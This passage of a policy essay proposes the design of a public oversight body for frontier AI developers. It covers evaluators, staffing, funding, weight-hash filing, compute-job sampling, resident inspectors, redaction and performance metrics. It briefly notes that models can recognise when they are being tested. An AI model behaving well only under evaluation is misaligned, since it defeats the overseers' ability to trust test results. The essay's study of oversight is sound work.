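California lets each developer write its own safety framework, while New York City wrote one formula for everyone. Developers know their models best, but they also interpret their own promises. A public formula is easier to enforce, but it can remain in effect long after people have found its flaws, as New York's median test has.

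Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a way to combine the two. The developer makes specific claims about safety, and evaluators try to verify or disprove them. If a company claims that its monitoring covers every internal use of a model, for example, an evaluator would look for a use that the monitoring misses. A cautious company could avoid any claim that might fail, so the oversight body should decide which claims every developer has to make.

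The body also has to decide when to test. Evaluators have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Models can also recognise when they are being tested, which makes their good behaviour harder to interpret. Evaluators who see the training and the company's controls don't have to rely on a single test before release.

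Brundage and colleagues would attach conditions to each finding and let the finding lapse when those conditions no longer hold. For example, a model might pass on the condition that it has no internet access. If the developer later connected it, the pass would expire without anyone having to prove that the model had become dangerous.

Developers could fairly object that they can't plan around tests that change and are partly secret. To help them plan, the body can publish the dangers it tests for, the claims it requires and the evidence it accepts, and keep only the test questions secret, as a school does with an exam.

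Publishing the standards won't settle every case, especially when the government wants to block a model. Lifland thinks contested judgements are unavoidable given the state of risk assessment, but he still supports the power to block models because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interests against their own. The government should give written reasons for a block and offer a fast appeal. If officials had to prove that 50 people would die before they could block a model, they could almost never do it.

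### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. But Anthropic chose its own evaluator, METR, much as a New York employer chooses its own auditor.

One option is to keep this market and regulate it. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US accounting board, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a lenient firm, and observe a cooling-off period when they move to or from the industry. Several of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they might gain from a larger market. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that it is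 a problem for auditors to be paid by the companies they audit, and call for urgent work on alternatives.

The oversight body could instead assign evaluators and pay them from a common fund. The Gujarat experiment, which also included rechecks and a bonus for accuracy, is good evidence for that approach.

Random assignment may achieve less in such a small field, where many evaluators know the people they evaluate. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for accountants.

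Paying evaluators centrally would still help, because an evaluator with friends at a company could criticise it without losing the next contract. The body can deal with personal ties case by case, for example by assigning someone whose partner works at OpenAI to assess Google's models. Excluding everyone with a friend in the industry would leave almost nobody competent to do the work.

### How many people it takes

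New York's new office has a budget for six people. A frontier body would need more, though perhaps not many more if it looked only at released models. Suppose there are 8 developers, each makes 6 major releases a year, and each release takes 10 person-weeks to evaluate. That is:

8 × 6 × 10 = 480 person-weeks

Each evaluator works 44 weeks a year, so the body needs 480 ÷ 44, or about 11 evaluators. The next table shows what happens if developers release twice as many models, or if each release comes with two internal models that take equally long to evaluate.

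| Assumption | Models a year | Person-weeks | Full-time evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 48 | 480 | 11 |
| Twice as many releases | 96 | 960 | 22 |
| Two internal models for each release | 144 | 1,440 | 33 |
| Both changes | 288 | 2,880 | 66 |

All these inputs are assumptions, and the figure of 10 person-weeks is the least certain. But including internal models affects the estimate more than doubling the number of releases would, so a legislature that adds them without adding staff gives the body more work than it can do. The figures also leave out managers, lawyers and security staff. If every developer had a resident team the size of METR's at Anthropic, those teams alone would need 48 people.

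The number of evaluators the body needs depends on its deadlines as well as its total workload. Under a 14-day wait, 10 person-weeks of work on a model takes five people, so 11 evaluators could handle only two models at a time. If four developers each finished a model in the same fortnight, the body would need 20 evaluators. Under a 60-day wait, 11 evaluators could handle nine models at once, so a longer wait can partly make up for a small staff.

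Civil-service salaries probably won't attract enough people who could work at the developers. The alternative is a separate pay scale. If each evaluator costs $500,000 a year, including benefits and equipment, the largest team in the table would cost $33 million a year, which is small for this industry but conspicuous in a public budget. Some evaluators would still leave for the companies. A cooling-off period would reduce that problem but make the job harder to fill, so the body might have to pay people while they wait.

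The body's funding could come from the legislature each year or from a levy on developers. Relying on the yearly budget is risky. In New York, one mayor created the post of algorithms officer and the next cut it. A levy might make the body reluctant to offend the companies that fund it, but companies can't withhold a compulsory payment the way a client can withhold a contract. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long recovered most of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates, although Congress still approves the total.

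How the body divides the levy also matters for Sacks's complaint about fixed costs. If eight developers split $33 million equally, each would pay about $4.1 million, which is 0.8% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.04% for one that earns $10 billion. A levy set as a percentage of revenue would remove this difference, though each company would still pay for its own risk assessments.

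### Finding what nobody reports

Developers' incident reports and employees' tips are the cheapest way to find violations, but they depend on someone choosing to speak up. An oversight body can also run its own checks.

annawang proposes one based on a "hash", a short fingerprint calculated from a model's exact weights. Before using a model internally for anything except safety testing, the developer would file its hash with an auditor and wait a set number of days, perhaps 10 at first and up to 90 later. If anyone changed the weights, the hash would change too. An inspector could therefore check whether a running model is the one on file, and the hash would give away nothing about how the model works.

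The hash can't expose a model that the developer never filed, so inspectors would also have to sample the company's computing jobs. If 2% of a large number of jobs use an unfiled model, the chance that a random sample of *n* jobs includes at least one of them is:

1 − 0.98^*n*

With 50 jobs the chance is about 64%, and with 150 it is about 95%. The sample can only include jobs on the list, but inspectors can compare the list with how long the company's chips were running. If the listed jobs account for only 70% of the chips' working time, inspectors should ask about the other 30%.

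Resident inspectors can notice things that sampling would miss, such as a team that has stopped following a procedure. But people who share an office for years may start to think alike, and familiarity can make a problem look normal. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten nearly through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had developed over years while resident inspectors were assigned to the plant.

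The nuclear commission has traditionally limited inspectors to about seven years at one plant, and it sends specialists from its regional offices. A frontier body should do both, though seven years is far too long in this field. Two might be enough for an inspector to learn how a company works without getting too close to it. The body would lose some knowledge with each rotation, so it shouldn't replace a whole team at once.

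### What the public gets to read

Frontier developers publish much more about their systems than New York's agencies do. But Amodei has conceded that in Anthropic's reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

An example from August shows how much that choice can matter. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. In a private version of the report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that a higher figure was plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public statement was accurate on that figure, and the company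 thought its own estimate was more likely too high than too low. But a speed-up of less than two could also mean 1.2, which would be much less worrying.

The public version could therefore come from the company, with a full copy for the regulator, or from the evaluators. METR's current arrangement is close to the second option. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without a company veto, although Anthropic can still demand that it redact some sensitive details.

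Anthropic defends redaction on the grounds that some information would help attackers or competitors. That justifies withholding evidence, but not making a conclusion vaguer. As with vendors' trade secrets, the developer could propose redactions and the oversight body could decide whether to accept them. The evaluators should also have to state whether the missing material would change a reader's view. The oversight body should always get the full report. Brundage and colleagues would guarantee the full report only to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, regulators.

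Some facts are almost always safe to publish, such as the number of incidents. California had to investigate OpenAI to find out that number. An attacker would learn very little from it, and the public could see how many incidents they hadn't heard about.

### Measuring whether the body does its job

A frontier AI oversight body that rarely looked for violations could truthfully report that it had no evidence there were many, as New York's consumer department did. The law should therefore specify what the body must measure.

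| Measure | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Share of covered models evaluated before internal use | Anything below 100% |
| Days between a request for records and a complete file | A rising average |
| Share of serious findings that the developer fixed on time | Many overdue fixes, or no serious findings at all |
| Share of known incidents that the developer reported itself | A low share |
| Share of deliberately planted flaws that evaluators found | Misses on dangerous abilities |

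These figures measure the body's work better than a count of reports would, but they don't show how many real flaws it missed. To estimate that, the body could occasionally have two teams test the same model independently and use the overlap between their findings. The same method could estimate how many tools are missing from New York's register. If one team finds 10 flaws, the other finds 8, and 4 of them are the same, the model has about 10 × 8 ÷ 4 = 20 flaws, of which the teams found 14. The true number is probably higher, because a flaw that is hard for one team to find is usually hard for the other.

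The body could report these results itself or have an outside auditor check them. Self-reporting is faster, but New York City's experience is a reason not to rely on it, since most of what the public knows about the city's weak enforcement comes from the state comptroller. Outside audits are slow. The comptroller's findings came out more than two years after enforcement began, long enough for a frontier developer to replace its models several times. The body should therefore publish its figures every three months, and an outside office such as the US Government Accountability Office should check a sample of them every year.

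The law could let individual tests expire unless the oversight body renews them, while keeping the body and its right of access permanent. This would be safer than setting an expiry date for the whole law, which would force the legislature to review the results but could also lead a company to wait for the law to lapse.

The law also has to cover the possibility that the oversight body opens late or never, since New York's algorithm office is already overdue. It could name an existing agency to take over the body's duties, access rights and levy the day after a missed deadline, and to keep them until the body is ready.
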